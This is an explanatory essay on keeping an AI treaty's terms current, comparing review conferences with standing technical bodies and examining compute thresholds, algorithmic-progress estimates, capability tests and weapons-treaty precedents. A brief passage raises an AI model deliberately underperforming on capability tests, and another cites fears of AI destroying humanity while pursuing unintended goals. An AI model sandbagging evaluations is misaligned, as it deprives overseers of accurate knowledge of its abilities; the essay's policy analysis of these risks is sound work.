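# Keeping the terms of an AI treaty current: five-yearly review conferences or standing technical bodies

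## What in an AI treaty has to be kept current, and by what legal routes?

An AI treaty, in the arms-control sense, is an agreement among states to limit or supervise the development of advanced AI. States have not yet concluded one. The survey of international rules in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes only one binding instrument, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It sets human-rights principles but does not limit what anyone may train. Researchers have drafted stricter treaties, but in all of them the terms that define which systems are covered go out of date and have to be revised. Arms control has traditionally left such revisions to review conferences, where all the parties meet, often every five years, and usually decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. The main alternative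 is a standing technical body, a permanent group of experts or officials that works between conferences.

Drafters usually state the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps in a training run. A treaty might ban every run above 10^25 FLOP because its negotiators believe that models beyond that scale could help a novice make a pathogen. If, two years later, a developer uses better algorithms and cleaner data to train a model that gives this help on only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the run would not break the treaty.

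The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Some existing models had already exceeded that limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model then close to the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They set the limit so low partly because they expect later models trained at the same scale to be more capable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise assumes that AI development will continue under a cap on computation, even one below common practice, because data and algorithms keep improving.

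### Purpose, metric, number and method

The parties to the imagined treaty could repair it in four places, and the repairs differ a good deal in political weight.

A treaty's purpose is what the states have promised one another to prevent. For Scher and colleagues, it is artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model that helps one person make a pathogen falls well short of that definition, so the parties would have to negotiate a new bargain to cover it. They may have signed with different dangers in mind. Finke lists autonomous AI, military instability, engineered pandemics and unemployment among the risks that might concern signatories. A ceiling on computation lets governments sign the same text for different reasons, but they would lose that advantage if they reopened the treaty's purpose.

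The metric is the property that the treaty measures. It is usually computation, but it can also be capability in tests or the developer's size or spending. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, combined two of these. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, says the amended bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computation cost over $100 million. A capability test would have caught the pathogen model in the example. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do before a developer trains it. Inspectors also need much closer access to the model to check test results than to check computation, which they can work out from the hardware and the running time. A government may refuse that access even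 if it has agreed to let foreigners count its chips.

Changing the number looks easier, and the European Union's legislators were willing to delegate it. Their AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and *Article 51* obliges the European Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary. Changing the number is more sensitive between rival powers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the four that name a strict limit range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Lowering a ceiling from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would outlaw any repeat of the training run that produced DeepSeek-R1 and of the one that produced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used roughly 5 × 10^24. Even drafters who share a purpose change their numbers. *Article II* of the model treaty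 published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. According to a note to the article, this is twice the limit that the book called clearly safe.

The method of counting or testing may decide whether a model complies, though it seems the most clerical of the four. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that no agreed standard exists for measuring training computation. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage on a broad dataset, while the EU adds synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The choice also matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. If the large model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the distillation a further 10^22, the small model falls well below a ceiling of 10^24 when inspectors count only the distillation,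 but exceeds it when they add the large model's computation. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require developers to count the original model's computation when they distil or compress a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That widened the law's reach without changing a figure in the Act. Scher and colleagues take a similar precaution by defining FLOP as the higher of the total operations and the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, so that a developer cannot reduce its count by switching to a coarser number format.

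### Six routes, from slow to fast

International law offers several ways to make such changes. The table orders them roughly by speed.

| Route | Who decides | Whom it binds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | The parties adopt a text, then each state accepts it separately | Normally only the states that accept | Once enough states have accepted, often two-thirds |
| Agreed interpretation at a review conference | All parties, usually by consensus | All parties, as a guide to the existing words | On adoption, but the chance comes only every few years |
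| Decision of an annual meeting | The parties, under a power in the treaty | All parties, if the treaty so provides | On the date in the decision |
| Tacit acceptance with opt-out | A majority of the parties adopts; silence counts as consent | All parties except those that object | On a preset date, unless too many object |
| Decision of an expert body subject to veto | The body, unless states overrule it | All parties | At once, or when the time for a veto runs out |
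| Automatic formula | The negotiators, in advance | All parties | Whenever the formula yields a new value |

The parties can agree on how to interpret a term, which lawyers call a subsequent agreement, and anyone who later interprets the treaty has to take it into account. They could use such an agreement to clarify the method of counting, for instance by agreeing that "training run" includes the generation of synthetic data. They could hardly use it to change the number, since 10^25 cannot honestly be read as 10^24.

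An annual meeting can change an annex outright if the treaty gives it the power. *Article III* of the *If Anyone Builds It* model treaty creates a conference of all parties, with one vote each, that meets at least once a year and may revise annexes on the recommendation of a smaller executive council. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances gives its parties a comparable power, called adjustment, over some of their control figures. If such a decision took effect within months, it would be faster than tacit acceptance, which is one reason to treat the order of the table as approximate.

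The automatic formula is the least tried of the six for AI. Some authors propose a limit in "effective compute", indexed to a base year much as a pension is indexed to prices. If the treaty fixed 10^25 FLOP at the efficiency of 2023, and better algorithms later halved the computation needed for the same result, the permitted amount would fall to 5 × 10^24 without a vote. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* objects that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, because the result depends on the measure of performance used, and that an efficiency index would miss changes in risk, such as those brought by better protective measures. Somebody would also have to publish the index, so the formula would still involve an expert body, and whoever chose the benchmark would in effect be changing the limit.

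Treaties commonly combine several routes for changing their terms and reserve the slow ones for the clauses that matter most, which are sometimes technical. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a simplified process for technical or administrative changes alongside formal amendment. According to an article-by-article analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the detailed provisions on on-site inspection are excluded from the simplified process. Those provisions look technical, but they determine when foreign inspectors may enter a state's territory.

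### SOLAS and the meaning of silence

Tacit acceptance gained much of its standing through shipping law. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, took charge of the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which came into force in 1965. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. IMO's *Conventions*, the agency's own account of its procedures, attributes this to the rule that a fixed share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had to expressly accept an amendment. As more states join a convention, the number needed to make up that share grows, until amending the convention takes more acceptances than bringing it into force did.

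In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that incorporated all the stalled amendments. It also changed the default, so that an amendment to most of the technical annex now takes effect on a fixed date unless enough governments object beforehand.

The procedure is set out in Article VIII, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces in a schedule. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties, including states outside the IMO, may take part in that session, and two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the amendment. Governments then have a fixed period to object, two years by default and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Otherwise it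 enters into force six months later for every government that has not objected. A government that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year.

An adopted amendment takes at least eighteen months to enter into force after the IMO sends it out, and the IMO says eighteen to twenty-four months is typical. It can take much longer. The committee adopted one set of amendments in May 2016 and provided, in a resolution that the UK government (2020) published, that they would count as accepted on 1 July 2019. They entered into force in January 2020, on the same day as further sets from November 2016, June 2017 and May 2018, according to the list in *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* on the legal database i-law. The delay came from the date the committee chose, and no government could have prolonged it by failing to ratify.

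Amendments to the IMO's own constitution still require express acceptance by two-thirds of the members. According to i-law, a November 1991 amendment that gave one committee a formal place in the text came into force in December 2008. Another, from 1993, took nine years, and i-law still lists a set adopted in December 2021 as not in force. The procedure probably doesn't explain all of the delay, since parliaments have little reason to hurry over the composition of a council. But requiring express acceptance also held up urgent matters, such as the 1971 amendments on the tanks of oil tankers, which have never entered into force (i-law, *1971 (Tanks) Amendments*).

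Three features of SOLAS bear on an AI treaty. First, tacit acceptance does not cover the whole convention. Changes to the articles, or to the general provisions in Chapter I of the annex, still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bind only those that accept. Second, a state that opts out of an amendment may find that its ships have trouble in foreign ports, because other states need not honour their certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Computing clusters don't visit ports, so an AI treaty would need some other consequence for objectors, perhaps reduced access to chips. Third, the tonnage rule lets the big shipping nations block an amendment on their own. If an AI treaty used computing capacity in place of tonnage, any one or two states that owned half of the world's AI chips could do the same.

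Tacit acceptance may still be too slow. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training computation every nine months, which means two doublings in even the eighteen-month minimum. Parties also can't easily add tacit acceptance later. The 1974 convention had to come into force by the old route, which took until May 1980.

### Advising, proposing and deciding

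The term "standing technical body" covers bodies with very different powers. Some only advise, and governments may ignore their reports. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is advisory and has no treaty limit to change. Other bodies propose changes, which gives them control over what states consider. A body that can decide changes the rule itself, and states that dislike the result must act to undo it.

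A single procedure can divide these powers among several bodies. Under *Article VII* of the 1991 convention on the marking of plastic explosives, an expert commission considers governments' comments on a proposed change to the technical annex and reports to a council. Only the council may then propose the amendment to the parties, who decide whether to adopt it, and it must take account of the views of states that produce explosives. The *If Anyone Builds It* model treaty gives its technical staff more power. They propose changes to definitions and safeguards, and their Director-General may alter the FLOP thresholds alone and immediately if delay would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless a majority of the executive council approves it.

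Scher and colleagues keep the thirty-day power but require the consent of every council member, at first only the United States and China. Their text is less clear about ordinary changes. Article III has the technical body "propose" changes to definitions, while Articles IV and XIV let it "modify" thresholds and "change" definitions, subject to a veto. The difference matters most when the council does nothing. If the body can only propose changes, the old limit stays in force while the council is deadlocked, so a limit that has to fall as algorithms improve would become outdated. If the body can make changes subject to a veto, the new limit applies until a member objects. That would keep the limit current, but it would also let the body loosen the treaty by raising a limit without any action from the council.

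Finke also considers letting the parties relax the limit only if a council of experts approves. The experts could stop governments from raising the limit, but would not choose or propose the number themselves. He expects states to resent this as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to join, because they may weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. One remedy he suggests is to ask the council a narrower question than whether AI is safe. The parties would name in advance the technical problems they consider central, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and the experts would judge only whether someone had solved them.

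## How fast would compute thresholds and capability criteria go out of date?

The faster the treaty's terms go out of date, the more work any such body would have. A compute threshold goes out of date mainly because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers express this progress as an annual factor. If the factor is 3, a developer could match a model trained this year with 9 × 10^24 FLOP by using 3 × 10^24 next year, or 10^24 the year after. Nobody knows the factor well. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found estimates whose error bars stretch from 1.1 to 300.

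### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Later work usually starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which concluded that the computation language models need for the same performance halves roughly every eight months, falling by a factor of about 3 a year. The figure describes past progress, because the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. It predates reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

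Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. Models reach the top scores on individual benchmarks too quickly for any one benchmark to show a long trend, so they used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of bigger training runs, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share a training recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). At the frontier, better methods and data added a further 0.297 units a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is roughly 6. The result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. The original Llama models give a factor of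 5 and Llama 2 gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the whole range with error bars runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

The highest serious estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty has the 10^24 limit. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least computation so far. On the median line, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average across levels, weighted by the author's judgement, gives a factor of 60. The author's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

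The factor of 6 describes models at the frontier, whereas MIRI's figures describe catch-up, or how quickly others become able to repeat a leading model's results with less compute, as the developer in the pathogen example did. Both matter for a treaty, but catch-up is the bigger threat to a ceiling that negotiators set after seeing a dangerous model.

Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10 a year, including gains from post-training (the further training that follows the long pre-training run), with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The review calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, and some tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. A common statistical shortcut, also used in the reviewer's earlier work, is to assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. According to one critic,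 this assumption alone could mean that the true rate is as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

### What the rates do to a fixed number

If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in 1/log10(g) years. It falls by a factor of g^5 between five-yearly conferences. The lowest rate in the table is the lower bound of Epoch's interval.

| Annual factor g | Years until the threshold is tenfold out of date | Drift over five years | FLOP needed after five years for what once took 10^25 |
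|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 32-fold | 3 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 243-fold | 4 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 1.3 | about 7,800-fold | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 16 | 0.8 | about 1 million-fold | 10^19 |
| 60 | 0.6 | about 780 million-fold | 1.3 × 10^16 |

The bottom rows are not credible as forecasts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years, so training a 10^25 model would take that laptop 300,000 years. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 60 each year, then after five years the same laptop could train an equivalent model in less than four hours.

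Such results arise partly because short series of models give extreme slopes. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Epoch AI points out that this pair, taken as a trend, implies an efficiency gain of 5^12 a year, or about 244 million times. Reasoning models also arrived between 2023 and 2025 and brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some benchmarks, which nobody can count on happening every year.

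A deeper objection is that a treaty might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from the growth of training runs, which a cap on training compute would stop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate.

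If that is right, a ceiling on computation would slow its own decay. I would not lean on it heavily, and neither does Epoch.

The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude. Models also improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which suggests that better data was a cause. A cap on training computation would not stop improvements of that kind. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably have to restrict AI research as well to hold progress back for more than a few months.

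The high rates hardly matter to the choice between conferences and standing bodies. Even a factor of 2 a year would leave the compute threshold off by a factor of 32 by the next five-yearly conference. The parties could allow for this by setting the threshold too low at the start, but at a factor of 3 a year they would need a 243-fold margin to last five years, and only a threefold margin if they revised the threshold annually.

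Wide safety margins would restrict a lot of ordinary AI work. Suppose negotiators believed that danger began at 10^25 FLOP and set the ceiling at 4 × 10^22. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and the treaty would ban training similar models in future. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute used in several harmful campaigns with the compute used in typical academic and business work. It concluded that thresholds low enough to block attacks with small models would significantly disrupt legitimate uses.

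The parties also could not safely fix a timetable of cuts in advance. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability improved almost twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before it, so a timetable set in 2023 would have been based on an outdated pace within a year.

### More models above the same line

Rising expenditure has the opposite effect. Some thresholds trigger licensing or monitoring rather than a ban, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists three proposals that put this lower tier at 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP. As training budgets grow, a fixed threshold at this tier covers more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier.

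Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models would exceed various compute thresholds. They projected that the computation used for AI worldwide would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative number of models above each threshold, with 90% intervals.

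| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

By the end of 2028, only about 27 of the 165 models would exceed 10^27 FLOP. The rest would be far behind the leaders, yet their developers would have to file the same reports. A threshold tied to the largest training run so far would instead cover 14 to 16 new models each year.

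Later counts, though limited, fit the forecast. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and mentions 22 more that might belong there, so the total had already reached the range forecast for December. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. In April 2026, the trade press article *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 line within months.

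Epoch AI's own forecast is similar, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The database omits many smaller models and all models that developers have kept secret. Epoch also counts DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built on, DeepSeek-V3, as one. A treaty that counted each variant separately would list many more models.

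Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a compute ceiling meant to prevent dangerous models, while growth in the number of models is a reason to raise the threshold above which developers must report to an agency. If a treaty used one number for both purposes, any revision would make it less suitable for one of them.

### When training computation is the wrong measure

Revising the threshold does not help if training computation no longer tracks what a model can do. One cause is inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass. A model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might match it by sampling many answers or reasoning for longer. The thresholds that the paper surveys in the EU, the United States and Britain all exclude inference.

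*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of performance include inference compute. This is harder for inspectors to measure than training compute, which has a fixed total once the run ends. People go on using a model for years, and each user can decide how much compute it uses. Barnett suggests that if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, perhaps only large clusters could supply it, and the treaty would already be monitoring those. Inspectors would still have to learn what the clusters were running, and the parties would have to negotiate that new duty as well as update a figure in an annex.

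A single change in development strategy can make a compute threshold fail for a whole generation of models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first model in OpenAI's main series to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year of frontier progress. A ceiling just below GPT-4.5's total could therefore have banned the weaker model and permitted the stronger one. Epoch did not expect GPT-6 to repeat the reversal, so the case doesn't show that training compute has stopped mattering.

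Distillation widens the gap. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A rule that also counts the larger model's computation narrows the gap, but only if inspectors can establish which model supplied the outputs.

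They would need the developer's records for much of this. When Epoch AI tried to infer training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it did not try to do this for reasoning models. It estimated that DeepSeek-V2 took 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, when the actual figure was 10^24. Under a ceiling of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, an error of that size would make a lawful model appear to break the limit.

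### Capability criteria and the tests behind them

A capability criterion avoids these problems because it concerns what a system can do, however the developer built it. A phrase such as "able to help a novice make a pathogen" might serve for decades, but the tests used to apply it go out of date much sooner.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues observed that most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and often within months, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer tells them apart. They estimated that the hardest benchmarks, including Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected that their method overstated the difficulty of new tests. Progress is also uneven between fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra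 had set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so which of them a treaty treated as more capable would depend on the test. Some benchmarks also have high error rates, and a treaty body would have to decide what to do about models it had judged on faulty questions.

Saturation would not always matter. If a treaty covered every model that scored above 50% on some test, a model that scored 97% would clearly be covered. Saturation becomes a problem when the danger lies beyond what the test can measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. If a treaty covered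 systems with a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, those tasks could not be used to identify them reliably.

Developers now compete for high test scores, but a developer that wanted to avoid a treaty's restrictions would want a low one. Results also depend heavily on the instructions, the software around the model and the amount of inference that the testers allow. If the parties wrote these test conditions into an annex, the annex would go out of date as developers found better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

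General tests can miss specialised dangers too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as an example of a regulatory proxy that failed, and proposes defining frontier AI as systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is within a year of the best. It acknowledges that a system trained on unusual data could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly overall. An AI model for biology might need its own tests, which somebody would have to write and keep secret.

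Any body that set capability criteria would therefore have to keep building new tests quickly. Ho and colleagues translate their trend into a doubling of time horizons about every five months. At that rate, adding tasks that raised METR's limit from 16 to 40 hours would extend the tests' useful life by less than seven months. Raising the limit to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would extend it by around seventeen months, but the testers would first need skilled people to spend a month on each task to establish how long it takes.

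## Can a definition be worded so that it needs no updating?

Thresholds and tests go out of date because they are based on AI as it was when they were written. The negotiators of the biological and chemical weapons treaties faced a similar problem with new germs and poisons. They used a general-purpose criterion, which defines a weapon by its intended use and so covers new ones automatically.

### The criterion in two weapons treaties

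The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. Article I, reproduced in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, bars the parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may hold a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but no vaccine programme could justify enough to fill warheads. The article covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies whether a chemist synthesises a toxin or extracts it from an animal.

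The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches the same result in two steps. Article II, as published by the treaty's implementing body, the OPCW, first defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It then counts every such chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention" and in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The treaty also lists chemicals in schedules, but Article II describes these as a tool for verification, so a chemical missing from them can still be a weapon.

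The difference between the schedules and the general definition mattered in 2020. In June an amendment added several nerve agents to the schedules, including two families that contain about 3 × 10^11 possible molecules, according to Kelle (2022) in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. In August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the list, but the general definition covered it. Navalny died in prison in 2024, and two years later five European governments announced that they had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. Russia had claimed that he died of natural causes, according to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026). The five governments could accuse Russia of violating both conventions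 whether or not either treaty named the toxin, and Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that they did.

A definition this broad makes compliance harder to judge. Kelle asks how an official can know whether someone intends a chemical as a weapon. Syria could keep chlorine after joining the chemical treaty in 2013 because it is used to purify water, and most of the later chemical attacks in its civil war used chlorine, according to Costanzi (2023) in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*. The parties also had to clarify the permitted purposes, deciding in 2021 that "law enforcement" does not cover spraying aerosols of opioids or other drugs that act on the central nervous system.

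The biological treaty has no standing verification system, a weakness that INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* considers more serious now that biotechnology is easier to obtain. Accusations under the treaty tend to remain suspicions. In 2021 the US State Department assessed that Chinese activities with both civilian and military uses "raise concerns" about compliance with Article I (quoted in a document on govinfo, the US government's publications site). The International Science Council (2025) would treat verification as a process of judgement, because research with both peaceful and hostile uses rarely allows a yes or no answer. A large part of a FLOP limit's appeal is that it does allow one, at least when inspectors can measure the training run.

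General wording did not remove the need to update lists either. States must declare their activities with scheduled chemicals, and inspectors concentrate on these chemicals. Costanzi complains that the schedules still reflect twentieth-century chemical warfare and include only one drug that acts on the central nervous system.

### An equivalent for AI

A direct translation to AI would ban systems of types and at scales that have no peaceful justification. Unlike a compute threshold, it would cover a small model that a government trained to design pathogens. It would do much less about general-purpose models, since their developers can always point to a peaceful use. Counting copies would not help inspectors the way measuring quantities of anthrax does, because anyone who has a model can copy it with almost no effort.

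Purpose is also the wrong test for the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues. They fear that an AI might destroy humanity while pursuing goals nobody meant to give it, which could happen even if its developer's aims were entirely commercial. They therefore define superintelligence by its power to destroy humanity, whatever its maker intended. Article I of their draft forbids developing it "by any means", which includes methods unlike today's, so better algorithms would never make this wording obsolete.

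They would not make it easier to apply, either. A chemist can measure the toxicity of a small sample, but no safe experiment could establish that a model is able to destroy humanity. The draft deals with this by requiring the parties to presume that a developer aims to create superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without authorisation. Inspectors then need to prove only the size of the run and the lack of permission.

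Under the European Union's milder presumption, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may still show that it poses no systemic risk (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The draft treaty's clause offers no such defence after the fact, although the treaty's technical body can authorise exceptions in advance, for instance for medical technology.

Under the draft, a developer must provide its code, its data and an estimate of the computation before any run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site confirm that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and training cannot start without their written consent. They can also compare the estimate with what the hardware can do. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about a week of continuous work to perform 10^22 operations and about two years for 10^24. The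 technical body can request copies of the model during training and pause the run if it sees worrying capabilities.

None of these checks would reveal in advance what the finished model could do. Tests on the copies might reveal a dangerous ability, but Heim and Koessler warn that it is difficult to prove a model lacks one, and that the model might deliberately perform badly. Inspectors who met an unfamiliar training method could see that it was not on the approved list, but could not easily tell whether it was a step towards superintelligence.

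The presumption therefore depends on limits that go out of date. Suppose better algorithms made a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP dangerous while the ceiling remained at 10^24. A developer that carried out such a run with approved methods and the inspectors' consent would not trigger the presumption. Its model would still be illegal if it proved superintelligent, but Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build such a model even once. The chemical treaty can work even when a new weapon is identified after its first use, because enough people survive to respond.

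### Thresholds that move by rule

If the number has to change, the treaty might specify how. Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed value that regulators revise from a dynamic value that moves automatically, for instance by staying one order of magnitude below the largest model. They argue that regulators should be free to correct even a dynamic threshold. They were writing about domestic regulation, where they think compute thresholds should be used to select models for closer scrutiny, but generally not to determine which safeguards those models need.

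One possible rule lowers the threshold by an agreed factor each year to offset algorithmic progress. If the threshold starts at T₀ and the factor is g, the threshold after t years is T₀ / g^t. Another rule sets the threshold in year t at M(t) / 10, where M(t) is the size of the largest known run that year. In the table, both thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP. The largest run is assumed to start at 10^26 FLOP and grow fourfold a year, the rate that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024.

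| Year | Falls by a factor of 3 a year | Falls by a factor of 10 a year | Largest known run | A tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

The falling threshold requires the parties to agree on g, and serious estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more than the two columns do. By the third year, a run of 10^23 FLOP would be lawful with a factor of 3 and ten times over the limit with a factor of 10. Governments whose companies wanted to train larger models would cite the low estimates, and governments that feared those companies would cite the high ones, so they would end up disputing what each state had promised.

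The error from a wrong value of g would also compound. If the treaty used 3 and the true factor was 10, a developer in the third year could lawfully train a model as capable as one that would have taken 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, or 37 times the original ceiling. If the treaty used 10 and the true factor was 3, the limit would be 37 times stricter than the parties had intended. The parties could measure g again each year, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using such efficiency-adjusted measures for now, partly because outsiders might need developers' proprietary information to verify them. They also doubt that risk keeps pace with efficiency, since society may learn to defend itself against a given capability, so they treat the rate of algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall.

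Even with a perfectly chosen factor, inspection would limit how far the threshold could fall. If it were divided by 3 each year, it would fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over six years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could then reach it in a week, so the parties would have to start monitoring much smaller clusters.

The pegged threshold needs no estimate of progress, but it rises as developers compete to train larger models. After three years it would be 64 times higher than at the start. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a model just below the threshold would then be as capable as one trained using the original algorithms and about 1,700 times the original threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered in the first year but not in the second, although it had become no safer. This may be tolerable for a reporting duty, because the peg keeps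 an agency's attention on a small number of leading developers.

The peg would be perverse as a ceiling. If every party obeyed it, nobody would train above a tenth of the existing record, so the record would stand and the ceiling would never move. Only a violator or a country outside the treaty could set a new record, which would raise the limit for everyone else. The word "known" is also a problem, because a government could hold its rivals to a lower threshold by keeping its own largest run secret.

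### Covering companies instead of models

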